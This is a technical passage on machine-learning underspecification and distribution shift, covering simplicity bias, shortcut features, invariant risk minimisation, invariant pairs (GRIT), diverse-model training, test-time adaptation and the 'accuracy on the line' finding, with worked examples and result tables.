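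For the peg, A multiplies the displacement by a single number c, and B can be any linear model. Suppose the training data contain only pulls to the east and west, so the total multiplier in that direction must be −2. Nothing in the data requires B to contribute to the north–south direction, so there the penalty keeps it at zero and the model's multiplier is just c. The penalty is lowest when

c = −2 / (1 + 2σ_b²/σ_a²).

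With the variances that Finzi and colleagues used in their experiments on physical systems (σ_a² = 100,000 and σ_b² = 1), c is almost exactly −2. The model predicts 2 newtons to the south for a 1 cm pull north, as the fully constrained model did. With equal variances, it predicts only 0.67 newtons.

Now suppose the north–south springs are stiffer and the true force is 3 newtons. If the data include pulls in all four directions, B supplies the difference between the two axes and the model fits both, which the constrained model could not do. If the data include only pulls to the east and west, the model still predicts 2 newtons and is off by 1, like the constrained model. A soft constraint therefore protects a developer from a wrong symmetry only if her training data contain evidence against it.

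Finzi and colleagues found the same pattern of benefits in simulated physical systems, over ten runs each. When the symmetry was exact, the soft version did nearly as well as a fully constrained network. When the symmetry was only approximate, as for a pendulum in wind, the soft version beat both the constrained network and an unrestricted one. When they deliberately specified the wrong symmetry, the soft version matched the unrestricted network, while the constrained one failed. On CIFAR-10 images, a network with a soft preference for convolution had an error of 12.6%, compared with 12.0% for a convolutional network and 37.6% for an unrestricted one.

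However, a soft preference for a symmetry does not guarantee that the network will respect it. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict how simulated robots move and measured how far each network departed from the chosen symmetry, where 0% means perfect symmetry. The soft preference reduced the departure from 98% to 32% for a hopping robot, but only from 36% to 31% for a four-legged one. Some departure is appropriate because these robots are only approximately symmetric. But for the four-legged robot, the network with the soft preference had a prediction error of 20% after 100 steps, compared with 16% for the unrestricted network.

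Developers can measure the remaining asymmetry only for the transformations they try. *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* (2026) therefore treats these measurements as diagnostics, not guarantees, and adds that a network can have little asymmetry and still make useless predictions. The extra branch also roughly doubles the size of the model, according to *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026).

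### A guarantee that depends on the preference

Flexible models seem to conflict with the guarantee for choosing among M candidates, whose margin grows with M. A network with millions of weights can represent an astronomical number of predictors. The countable-hypothesis bound, which Wilson uses to explain why such networks can still generalise, replaces the number of candidates with a preference among them. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor h satisfies

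R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

Here R̂(h) is the average loss on n independent training examples, and R(h) is the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. Δ is the range of the loss, which is 1 if the loss counts errors. The weight P(h) expresses how strongly the developer prefers h. She must fix the weights before seeing the data, and they must sum to at most 1.

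The proof divides the permitted failure probability δ among the predictors according to their weights. By Hoeffding's inequality, the bound for a single predictor h fails with probability at most P(h)δ. These probabilities sum to at most δ, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. A predictor with a larger weight gets a larger share of δ and therefore a narrower margin. With M equally weighted candidates, P(h) is 1/M and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Because the bound holds for all predictors at once, it covers whichever one training selects, and the developer can use the training error without setting data aside.

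To express a preference for simplicity, she can set P(h) = 2^(−K), where K is the number of bits needed to describe h in some fixed code. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 8 percentage points for a predictor that takes 1,000 bits to describe and 19 points for one that takes 5,000. The margin depends on how far the trained network can be compressed, not on how many weights it has. Wilson cites a bound of this family that puts the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters below 16.6%, with at least 95% confidence.

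The bound holds even if the preference in the formula is wrong or isn't the one that training followed, though a poor choice widens the margin. A narrow margin is therefore no evidence that the preference suits the deployment. Suppose h₁ predicts the sign of x₁, h₂ predicts the sign of x₂, and neither makes errors in training. If the developer gives h₂ a weight of 0.99 and h₁ a weight of 0.01, then with 10,000 examples the bound on the error is 1.2% for h₂ and 1.9% for h₁. Both bounds are valid on the training distribution, but if the label follows x₁ in deployment, h₂ is wrong on every input there and h₁ on none.

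The limit comes from the first step of the proof, which uses Hoeffding's inequality to relate the average loss on a sample to the expected loss on the distribution it was drawn from. The bound therefore doesn't apply to any other distribution. A simplicity preference can explain why a flexible network does well on held-out data, but to explain why it does well after a shift, we must also assume that the simple solution is the one that continues to hold.

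### Why neural networks favour simple functions

Neural networks are usually trained without a penalty on description length, yet they often behave as if they had one. Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), using an enlarged version of Mitchell's example. Their inputs had seven yes-or-no features, which gives 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, ways to label them all. They drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which labelling each draw produced. They measured the complexity of a labelling, K, by how short a compression method could make its list of 128 labels.

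The probability that the untrained network produced a particular labelling fell roughly in proportion to 2^(−K), where K is the labelling's complexity. The number of labellings with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects nearly cancel, and the network was about equally likely to produce any level of complexity. By contrast, a labelling chosen uniformly at random is almost always complex.

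Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ labellings fit such a training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better on the test inputs than guessing. The networks did far better than guessing when the true labelling was simple.

To check that simplicity was the cause, the researchers weakened the preference by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. The altered network still produced the simplest labellings about 10²⁵ times as often as the average labelling, but it generalised much worse than the original on simple targets. The number of labellings grows with their complexity, and even this preference was too weak to offset that growth. Both networks did badly on very complex targets. The pattern was similar on small image datasets, although there the researchers could not calculate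 all the probabilities and had to use a different measure of complexity.

The preference seems to come mainly from the architecture. Mingard and colleagues found that the labellings reached by stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, had nearly the same distribution as those found by drawing random weights and keeping only the draws that fit the data. Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until a network's loss was low enough, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. He suggests that simple solutions occupy most of the space of weights that fit the data, and that their share grows with network size.

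These experiments show that good accuracy on data like the training data does not require a special optimiser, but the optimiser could still affect deployment behaviour. In the linear example, the starting weights changed the deployment error without changing the validation error, an effect that comparing test accuracy could not have detected.

### What counts as simple

Whether a function is simple depends on how one describes it. In Aguilar and colleagues' experiment, the repeating sine function was hard to extend from the raw input but trivial for a network that received the input's sine and cosine. Wilson points out that the choice of programming language changes the length of a function's shortest description by at most a fixed amount, typically no more than kilobytes, which is negligible beside a large dataset. The choice therefore has little effect on a bound on average error, but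 it can change which of two predictors is preferred when both fit equally well. One kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, which changes the weight 2^(−K) by a factor of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, enough to reverse their ranking.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, showed that architecture can reverse the order in practice. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and trained networks to tell the groups apart. To each colour image they added a fourth channel containing a faint pattern buried in noise. The sign of the pattern gave the label, so a linear rule could solve the task from the fourth channel alone. Solving it by recognising the objects requires a much more complicated rule.

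A fully connected network always used the linear rule, but two convolutional networks, LeNet and ResNet-18, used it only for some patterns. Before training, a network's output is more sensitive to some input patterns than to others, and which ones depends on its architecture. When the added pattern was one to which a convolutional network was most sensitive, the network used only the fourth channel. Otherwise, it ignored that channel and learned to recognise the objects, although this required a more complex rule that was less accurate on the test set.

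All the patterns were equally simple by the usual geometric standard, since each allowed a linear rule and rotating the input space turns one pattern into another. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tuned the amount of noise to make the switch between rules clear, so the experiment doesn't show how often networks learn something other than a linear rule on natural data. It does show that the task alone isn't enough to tell which solution will be simple for a network. Arguments that training will favour aligned behaviour because it is simpler, or disfavour it because it is more complex, depend on the same unsettled measure of simplicity.

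### When the simpler feature is a shortcut

A preference for simplicity is harmful when the shortcut is the simpler of two features that fit the data. Suppose a rule based on violet ink takes 100 bits to describe, a rule based on the mole's appearance takes 120, and both classify every training photograph correctly. If the network reaches each rule with probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the rule's description length in bits, it is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely to learn the ink rule. Adding more photographs of the same kind doesn't change these odds, because both rules fit them too.

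Photographs that break the link between ink and melanoma change the odds, because the ink rule can fit them only by listing them as exceptions. Identifying one photograph among 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so two exceptions add about 34 bits and make the ink rule longer than the other rule. Real networks don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but it shows why a few well-chosen counterexamples can do more to favour the other rule than many additional ordinary examples.

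In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where the usual preference for simple functions is a poor choice. Earlier work had identified the standard activation function, ReLU, as an important source of this preference. ReLU outputs zero for negative values and leaves positive values unchanged. The researchers replaced it with a curve that could take almost any shape, defined by about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network from scratch with a fixed curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to reduce the network's error on validation data.

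For classifying images, the learned curves gave little or no improvement, and those that started from ReLU ended up close to a smooth variant already in wide use. When the networks instead had to predict the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, learned curves clearly raised accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned curves closed the gap. The best level of complexity differed between datasets. In modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, learned curves made training about ten times as fast.

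To test for shortcuts, they made images that combined a handwritten digit from MNIST with a photograph from CIFAR-10. In training, either half was enough to predict the label. They then tested each network on images where one half was informative and the other was random. The ReLU network relied on the digits, and when only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. Replacing ReLU with a curve learned for this purpose made the network rely more on the photographs, without any change to the training images.

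Teney and colleagues could learn that curve only because they had validation images in which the photograph predicted the label and the digit did not. The information about which feature to use came from those images. With enough further training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digits, and its accuracy on photographs never matched that of a network trained where only the photographs were informative. The networks were small and simple, and the researchers do not claim to have a method for handling distribution shift.

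### Attention functions in a language model

The same problem arises in language models. In *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026) varied how a transformer weighs the earlier words in a text when it predicts the next one. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns a weight to every earlier word. In the standard design, a function called softmax makes each head's weights add up to 1, so a head can attend more to one word only by attending less to others. A sigmoid function sets each weight separately, so a head can attend strongly to many words at once.

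They trained models with 124 million parameters and 12 heads per layer on a large collection of web pages. The five versions had 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 sigmoid heads per layer, and their remaining heads used softmax. Using sigmoid instead of softmax added no parameters. They trained each version with the same five seeds, and for each seed the versions shared initial weights and the order of training data. Without further training, they measured perplexity on held-out web pages and on 15 other kinds of text. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the actual next word a higher probability. The table gives averages over the five seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

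| Text | All softmax | Half and half | All sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (validation) | 21.26 (0.01) | 21.37 (0.04) | 21.79 (0.06) |
| News | 24.47 (0.08) | 24.75 (0.06) | 24.81 (0.21) |
| Tweets | 133.65 (2.18) | 140.10 (4.08) | 152.92 (12.00) |
| Program code | 14.40 (0.79) | 13.77 (1.03) | 11.67 (1.06) |
| Biomedical papers | 64.29 (1.97) | 60.51 (3.75) | 47.24 (1.98) |
| Scientific preprints | 104.98 (2.78) | 99.50 (7.12) | 76.86 (2.03) |

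On web pages, the all-sigmoid model's perplexity was only 2.5% higher than the all-softmax model's, but on scientific preprints the all-softmax model's was 37% higher. The raw gap grew from 0.53 to 28 points, but this exaggerates the change because every model's perplexity is much higher on preprints. Measured by average loss (the logarithm of perplexity), the gap was about 13 times as large on preprints as on web pages. It was smaller on news than on web pages, so the choice between sigmoid and softmax matters under some shifts and not others.

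Kang and colleagues suggest that softmax suits short, informal texts, where a few words carry most of the information, and that sigmoid suits long technical texts, where the relevant material is spread out. A single scale from one kind of text to the other accounts for 78.3% of the variation in how the 15 domains responded to the mixtures. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and two of the domains don't fit it well. They tested only one model size, one training collection and one pair of functions, so the pattern may not hold for much larger models.

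Across seeds, models with nine sigmoid heads had a standard deviation of 0.02 on web pages and 10.57 on scientific preprints. The preference built into the architecture and the arbitrary choice of seed both had effects that barely showed up in ordinary validation.

### Choosing a preference by validation score

Validation can rule out a preference that conflicts with the training distribution. On CIFAR-10, for example, it would rule out the unrestricted network, which has 37.6% error. But when several preferences all suit the training distribution, as the three values of γ did in the cubic example, validation cannot be used to choose among them.

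Where scores do differ slightly, the ranking may be wrong for the deployment. A developer who compared the five attention mixtures on web pages would choose the all-softmax model or the one with three sigmoid heads, which tied at 21.26. Either is a good choice for tweets but a poor one for scientific papers. A larger validation set or more seeds would only confirm the web-page ranking, which does not apply to scientific papers. The all-sigmoid model's disadvantage on web pages was already statistically clear (p < 0.001). A stricter threshold could even do harm. All five mixtures pass a limit of 22 on validation perplexity, but a limit of 21.5 excludes the one that does best on eight of the 15 other kinds of text.

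A developer who knows where the model will be used can compare preferences on a sample from that setting, as Teney and colleagues did with their combined images. This is unusually easy for a language model's perplexity, because the next word in any text serves as the label. If the developer doesn't know where the model will be used, mixing the two functions offers limited protection. One of the two unmixed designs was the worst of the five on 13 of the 15 kinds of text, but on scientific preprints, using three sigmoid heads out of twelve lowered the perplexity only from 104.98 to 100.84.

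## Adding information that the training data lack

A single example on which two predictors disagree can distinguish them, even when collecting more training data of the same kind never would. Suppose the predictors disagree on one training input in 100,000. A developer who draws 10,000 more examples at random has about a 90% chance of seeing none on which the predictors disagree. If the predictors disagree only on inputs that never occur in training, as in the linear example, drawing more training examples at random will never distinguish them. One example chosen because the predictors disagree on it is enough, provided its label is correct. If 10% of labels are wrong, a developer who relies on one such example will choose the wrong predictor 10% of the time, but taking a majority vote over five such examples reduces this to less than 1%.

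The developer has to get the missing information from outside the training data. She can record which source each example came from, supply pairs of inputs that should receive the same answer, or train several models that disagree and find out which is right.

### Data from several environments

Shortcuts often vary in strength from one source of data to another. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cow photographs from two countries, where 80% show green pasture in one and 90% in the other. Pasture predicts cows well in both countries, but not equally well, whereas a cow's shape is the same everywhere. Developers usually shuffle all their data together and so lose track of which source each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues keep each source separate as an "environment", a set of examples of the same variables measured under particular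 conditions.

A version of their worked example predicts the severity of an illness, y, from a cause c and a symptom s. The cause has variance σ², y is c plus random noise of variance σ², and s is y plus random noise of variance 1. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. A least-squares model fitted to the pooled data gives c a weight of about 0.06 and s a weight of about 0.94. Its average squared error is 0.94, while a c-only model has an error of 15. But if a drug suppresses the symptom in deployment, so that s is always 0, the pooled model's error at σ² = 10 rises to about 19. If some other condition holds s at 100, it rises to about 8,800. The c-only model's error stays at 10 in both cases.

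Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation Φ of the input on which one final predictor w is the best choice in every training environment. If Rₑ is the error in environment e, the objective is to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every environment e.

This is hard to optimise directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. They treat Φ as the whole predictor, multiply its output by a number w, and measure whether the error would fall if w moved away from 1:

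minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

For the predictor a·c + b·s, the slope in an environment with variance σ² is zero exactly when

σ²(a + 2b − a² − 2ab − 2b²) = b².

In a single environment, many pairs of a and b satisfy this equation, including the ordinary best fit. It holds for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if the bracket is zero, so b must also be zero, and then a is either 0 or 1. The model with a = 0 uses none of its inputs and has twice the error of the model with a = 1, so the first term of the objective rules it out, and two environments are therefore enough to identify the cause.

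However, the penalty must be strong: the objective is lower for the model that uses only c than for the pooled model only if λ is above about 41. Ordinary validation can't guide a developer to that value, because the model that uses only c has 16 times the pooled model's error on the training distribution. This is a structural failure rather than a case of underspecification. In their simulations, Arjovsky and colleagues chose λ by the results in one particular environment.

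### When invariant risk minimisation fails

IRM assumes that the relation between the causes and the outcome is the same in every environment, apart from the amount of noise. It also needs environments in which the spurious correlations differ in strength. Two random halves of one dataset are useless, because every correlation is equally strong in both. Similarly, if violet ink accompanies melanoma equally often at every training hospital, the penalty does not reduce a network's reliance on the ink. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations or destroy the stable relation.

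The number of training environments also matters. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, invariance across sufficiently varied training environments extends to all environments if there are at least about d − r + d/r training environments. Here d is the number of inputs and r is the number of dimensions the representation keeps. With 100 inputs and ten dimensions, that means 100 environments. Two were often enough in their experiments, but they could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

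With too few environments, several predictors can satisfy the constraint, and training picks the one with the lowest error, which may use a shortcut. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) cites a result that IRM can fail to remove shortcuts unless there are more environments than spurious features. It also shows that a predictor can be invariant because it uses too little information. Suppose an illness has two causes, and the second is equally common at all the training hospitals. A model that uses only the first cause can satisfy IRM, but it will give wrong predictions at a hospital where the second is more common. The paper's method adds a second representation to capture the predictive information that the first representation should not contain. The paper also notes that in earlier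 comparisons on real datasets, ordinary training was competitive with such methods.

The developer's crucial choice is what counts as an environment. The penalty adds little computation. Most of the effort goes into collecting data under enough different conditions and recording where each example came from.

### Pairs that should receive the same answer

A pair of inputs can show directly which differences a model should ignore, as with Winkler and colleagues' photographs of the same moles with and without ink. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025) call such inputs invariant pairs in *GRIT*. The pairs don't need to be labelled with a diagnosis, because they show only that the answer should be the same for both inputs.

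GRIT works on features, the numbers that a pretrained network computes from an input. Let φ(x) be the list of features for input x. For each of k pairs, the method computes the difference δⱼ = φ(xⱼ) − φ(xⱼ′), and then the matrix

C = (1/k) Σⱼ δⱼδⱼᵀ.

The leading eigenvectors of C are the directions in which the paired inputs differ most. GRIT removes the top r of these directions from every feature list, and the developer trains a predictor on what remains. The predictor cannot respond to the removed directions, so the constraint is hard, but it is estimated from examples rather than derived from a known symmetry.

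In the linear example, one pair is enough. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) differ only in x₂, so GRIT removes x₂, and training then gives x₁ a weight of 1. If the two inputs also differ by 0.2 in x₁, GRIT removes a slightly tilted direction, which leaves weights of 1.25 and −0.25 and a deployment error of 0.25. Adding a second pair with a difference of −0.2 in x₁ makes the unwanted differences cancel in C, and the error returns to zero. Individual pairs can therefore be inaccurate as long as their unwanted differences are not all in the same direction.

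A common alternative is to penalise differences between a model's predictions for the two members of a pair, by adding λ(1/k) Σⱼ (w·δⱼ)² to the training error. Unlike GRIT, this penalises every direction in which the pairs differ, including directions in which they differ only through noise. With the same two imperfect pairs, a very weak penalty gives a deployment error below 0.01, but λ = 26 halves both weights and raises the error to 0.29.

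### How many pairs, and how much noise

If the pairs have no noise, GRIT needs only as many pairs as there are directions to remove, provided the pairs cover all of them. With noise, it needs more. Bai and colleagues assume that some linear part of the features predicts the label in the same way in every environment. They also assume that the noise in the pairs is random, with mean zero and the same variance σ² in every direction. Let g be the strength of the weakest unwanted variation among the pairs, and d the number of features. If GRIT removes the right number of directions and k is at least d + ln(1/η), then with probability at least 1 − η the extra deployment loss from misjudging the directions is at most a constant times

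(√(σ²/g) + σ²/g) · √((d + ln(1/η)) / k).

Quadrupling the number of pairs therefore halves this limit. Adding pairs that cover a rare variation may help more than adding pairs of a kind the developer already has, because the weakest variation determines g. The constant depends on the model and the size of the shift, so the formula gives the rate of improvement but not how many pairs to collect.

If r, the number of directions removed, is too small, some unwanted variation remains, and a model that uses it can fail under a large enough shift. If r is too large, GRIT may discard features that the model needs.

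The revised version of the paper tests the method on two standard problems. In ColoredMNIST, introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues, the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so recognising every digit correctly would give only 75% accuracy. Colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the type of bird. Bai and colleagues made 256 pairs that showed the same digit in both colours, and 240 that showed the same bird against land and water. They used frozen features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, and averaged results over ten seeds. The table gives test accuracy for ColoredMNIST and, for Waterbirds, accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it was lowest.

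| Problem and training method | No pairs | Consistency penalty | GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST, ordinary training | 17.0% | 57.2% | 67.9% |
| ColoredMNIST, IRM | 59.9% | 61.3% | 70.3% |
| ColoredMNIST, GroupDRO | 30.9% | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 52.7% | 66.8% | 70.1% |
| Waterbirds, IRM | 47.8% | 77.9% | 78.8% |
| Waterbirds, GroupDRO | 79.8% | 81.7% | 81.9% |

GroupDRO concentrates training on the group with the highest error. On Waterbirds it used labels for all four combinations of bird and background, so the pairs could add little. It did slightly better with GRIT than with the consistency penalty, but the difference could be due to chance. Without pairs, IRM did much better than ordinary training on ColoredMNIST but worse on Waterbirds. GRIT improved all eight training methods that Bai and colleagues tried on both problems, and beat the consistency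 penalty in 15 of the 16 comparisons.

Besides the pairs, these experiments used outside information in the validation data. Bai and colleagues chose the settings, including r, with validation data that had group labels for Waterbirds and came from held-out colour environments for ColoredMNIST. They did this for all the methods, so the comparison is fair, but a developer with pairs and only ordinary validation data might not achieve the same accuracy.

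A test with two shortcuts shows why coverage matters. In the UrbanCars training data, both the background and a nearby object predict the type of car. Bai and colleagues fixed the number of pairs at 256 and varied how many changed the background and how many changed the object.

| Pairs used by GRIT | Accuracy when only the background misleads | Accuracy when only the object misleads | Worst-group accuracy |
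|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
| 256 background | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| 128 of each | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% |
| 256 object | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |

Training on pairs that differed only in background made the model more vulnerable to misleading objects than ordinary training did, presumably because it relied more on the objects once it couldn't use the background. A developer who knows about only one shortcut may therefore make the model rely more on another.

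Whoever makes the pairs decides what the model should ignore. If they pair two moles that look alike but need different treatment, they teach the model to ignore a difference that matters. Digital editing can produce pairs with little effort, but a clinic that wants real pairs must photograph each mole twice. GRIT needs little computation because the pretrained network stays fixed and the method finds the directions only once.

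### Several models and a choice between them

A developer may not know in advance which shortcuts to look for. She can instead train models that use different features and then choose among them. The method that Teney and colleagues used in *Predicting is not Understanding* trains several models together on the same data and penalises them for relying on the same features. It measures this reliance by a model's input gradient, ∇f, which shows how much the output would change with a small change in each part of the input. For models i and j, the independence penalty at each training input is

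cos²(∇fᵢ, ∇fⱼ),

which is zero when the two gradients are at right angles.

Independence ensures that the candidate models differ, but not that any of them is right. A linear model's input gradient is its weights. In the linear example, the models (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the training data and have gradients at right angles, so they incur no penalty, and one of them is the perfect model. But the models (2, −1) and (⅓, ⅔) also incur no penalty and fit the training data equally well, and their deployment errors are 4 and about 1.8.

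With images there is a further difficulty. Models can satisfy the penalty by relying on different isolated pixels, even if they give the same answers on every natural photograph. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty,

‖proj(∇fᵢ) − ∇fᵢ‖²,

where proj keeps only the part of the gradient that corresponds to natural variation between images. The method learns this variation from unlabelled images, ideally including the kind expected in deployment. If the developer of the linear model had only training inputs, where x₂ = x₁, every natural change would lie along a single line and no two gradients could be at right angles.

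Teney and colleagues tested both penalties on collages of four small pictures, any one of which was enough to predict the label. An ordinary model used only the handwritten digit and did no better than guessing when only one of the other pictures was informative. They then trained eight models with both penalties, fine-tuned them and combined the best ones. For each picture, they took the model that did best when only that picture was informative. These models averaged 85.4% accuracy, almost the same as the 85.5% from training directly on such data. With the independence penalty alone, the best models chosen the same way averaged only 71.9%, even when 1,024 were trained.

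For Camelyon17, the benchmark of tumour images from several hospitals, they trained 12 linear classifiers on the features of a fixed pretrained network. The table shows the accuracy of the best classifier on the test hospitals, averaged over six seeds.

| Method | Accuracy on the test hospitals |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.4% |
| Independence penalty | 74.6% |
| Independence, restricted to natural variation | 81.6% |
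| The same, with fine-tuning and combination of models | 82.5% |

The gain shows that the pretrained network already computed features that work at new hospitals, but ordinary training of the final layer did not use them well. However, Teney and colleagues picked the best classifier by its accuracy on the test hospitals, so these figures assume a perfect choice. The independence penalty also produced classifiers that did worse than ordinary training, which a developer could choose by mistake. The best classifier for one group of new hospitals was typically not the best for the other, so labels from one hospital may not be reliable for choosing a model for another.

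The developer can use labelled deployment images to choose between the models. With 12 candidates and 1,000 randomly drawn images, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the chosen model's true accuracy is at most about 5 percentage points below its measured accuracy. Without labels, a specialist could inspect which parts of an image each model uses, or the developer could apply a rule suited to the task.

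Memory use grows in proportion to the number of models, while training time grows more slowly because the models can share computation. The models can also share a pretrained network, but its weights must stay fixed, or the network could satisfy the penalty by copying the same feature into several channels. Teney and colleagues compare their approach with two others from the same period that trained models to disagree as much as possible on shifted inputs. Those approaches trained only two models, which could not cover all four pictures in a collage.

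### Keeping several hypotheses during deployment

Test-time adaptation offers a way to use several solutions without choosing one. Shamsi and colleagues, whose five adaptation runs had nearly equal entropy but very different accuracy, propose adapting several copies of a model together. Each copy has its own normalisation layers, which rescale the values that pass through a network, and all the copies share the remaining weights. The copies adapt to the incoming images by minimising

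(1/K) Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ) + λΩ,

where K is the number of copies, θᵢ contains the normalisation weights of copy i, ℓ is the entropy of its predictions, and Ω is lower when the copies differ more. One version of Ω rewards different predictions. Another is meant to penalise similar input gradients, as in Teney and colleagues' method, although the published formula has a minus sign that would reward similarity instead, presumably a misprint. The system then combines the predictions of all the copies.

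Shamsi and colleagues tested the method on severely corrupted ImageNet images that arrived one at a time. A transformer that classifies images averaged 60.6% accuracy over 15 corruptions with DeYO, an existing method that adapts a single copy of the model. Adapting several copies independently raised the average to 62.2%, and adding the gradient penalty, which makes the copies differ, raised it to 63.1%. Using several copies therefore accounted for 1.6 of the 2.5 percentage points gained.

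On a mixture of all 15 corruptions, the gradient version reached 61.4% with the transformer, compared with 57.8% for SAR, the best method that adapts a single copy. But with a ResNet-50, it reached 34.4%, compared with 38.1% for SAR. Shamsi and colleagues describe their method as 3 points better than the best existing one on that network, but their results support a gain of that size only over DeYO.

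On images with zoom blur, the gradient version made results more consistent between seeds for both models but improved accuracy for only one. With the transformer, it reduced the standard deviation between seeds from 4.8 percentage points to 0.1 and raised accuracy from 38.4% to 50.7%. With the ResNet-50, it reduced the standard deviation from 4.3 points to 0.2, but accuracy fell slightly, from 26.1% to 25.6%.

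Combining predictions avoids an explicit choice between copies, but it doesn't supply the labels that would show which copy is right. In the linear example, averaging the models (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the solution that gradient descent reaches from zero, which has a deployment error of 1. Using three copies also takes about three times as much computation per prediction as using one, for as long as the system is in use, whereas the developer only has to collect labels once to choose a single model.

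## How closely validation scores track performance after a shift

A developer without deployment labels can still rank candidate models by validation score. Without further assumptions, she has no theoretical reason to trust that ranking after a shift, yet on many benchmarks it holds very closely. On others it fails or even reverses, depending on the shift and on how the candidates differ.

### Accuracy on the line

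*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. It plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line.

The line appears most clearly on stretched axes. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so Miller and colleagues replaced each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the inverse of the normal distribution function, which has no upper limit. The line then has the form

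Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) = m · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + c.

With m = 1 and c = −0.5, for example, validation accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% correspond to accuracies of 78%, 87% and 97% after the shift. A validation score can therefore predict deployment accuracy even when the two differ.

The table shows how well a line fitted the results under several shifts. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, measured on the stretched scale. The last column gives √(1 − R²), which is how far models typically fall from the line, as a percentage of the standard deviation of their shifted accuracies.

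| Shift | Models | R² | Remaining scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to a second test set collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 to similar pictures from another source | 949 | 0.991 | 9% |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 to images from 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 | 24% |
| Wildlife cameras to new locations, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 | 34% |
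| Wildlife cameras to new locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 | 68% |

The satellite result is especially encouraging because the shift comes from a real application and the shifted score is accuracy in the region of the world where the model is least accurate. In a detailed study of one CIFAR-10 shift, changing a network's size, regularisation, training time or amount of training data moved models along the line rather than off it.

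Fitting the line, however, requires labelled data from the shifted distribution. Without such data, a developer does not know the slope or whether the scores follow a line at all. Miller and colleagues suggest that a trend found under one shift will probably hold under similar ones, as it did for four replacements for the CIFAR-10 test set. The developer still has to judge whether her own shift is similar enough.

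### Why models fall on a line

Miller and colleagues derived such a line for a simple case. An input x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For a given label, x follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier predicts the sign of θ·x, where θ is a vector of length 1, and its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ). The shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and multiplies σ by γ. It follows that

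Φ⁻¹(after) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(before) + (β/γσ) · θ·Δ.

The first term puts every classifier on the same line. The second term varies between classifiers, but two unrelated directions are almost at right angles when the number of dimensions, d, is large, so θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d. With 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, and the classifiers stay very close to the line.

This argument requires the shift to be unrelated to the classifier. Miller and colleagues note that the linear trend can fail if an adversary chooses the shift after seeing the models. By the same reasoning, a shortcut could make it fail without an adversary. If some networks have learned to rely on ink and the deployment photographs have none, the shift lies along a direction those networks use, so θ·Δ is no longer small for them.

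Random noise can also break the linear relationship between accuracy before and after a shift. Suppose one classifier uses a feature with mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and another uses a feature with mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. Both have an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84%. Adding noise of standard deviation 1 to both features reduces the first classifier's accuracy to 76% and the second's to 54%. If the noise instead had the same standard deviation as the feature it was added to, both accuracies would fall to 76%. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. With noise of equal strength in every direction, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44, but with noise that had the same covariance as the images, R² was 0.93.

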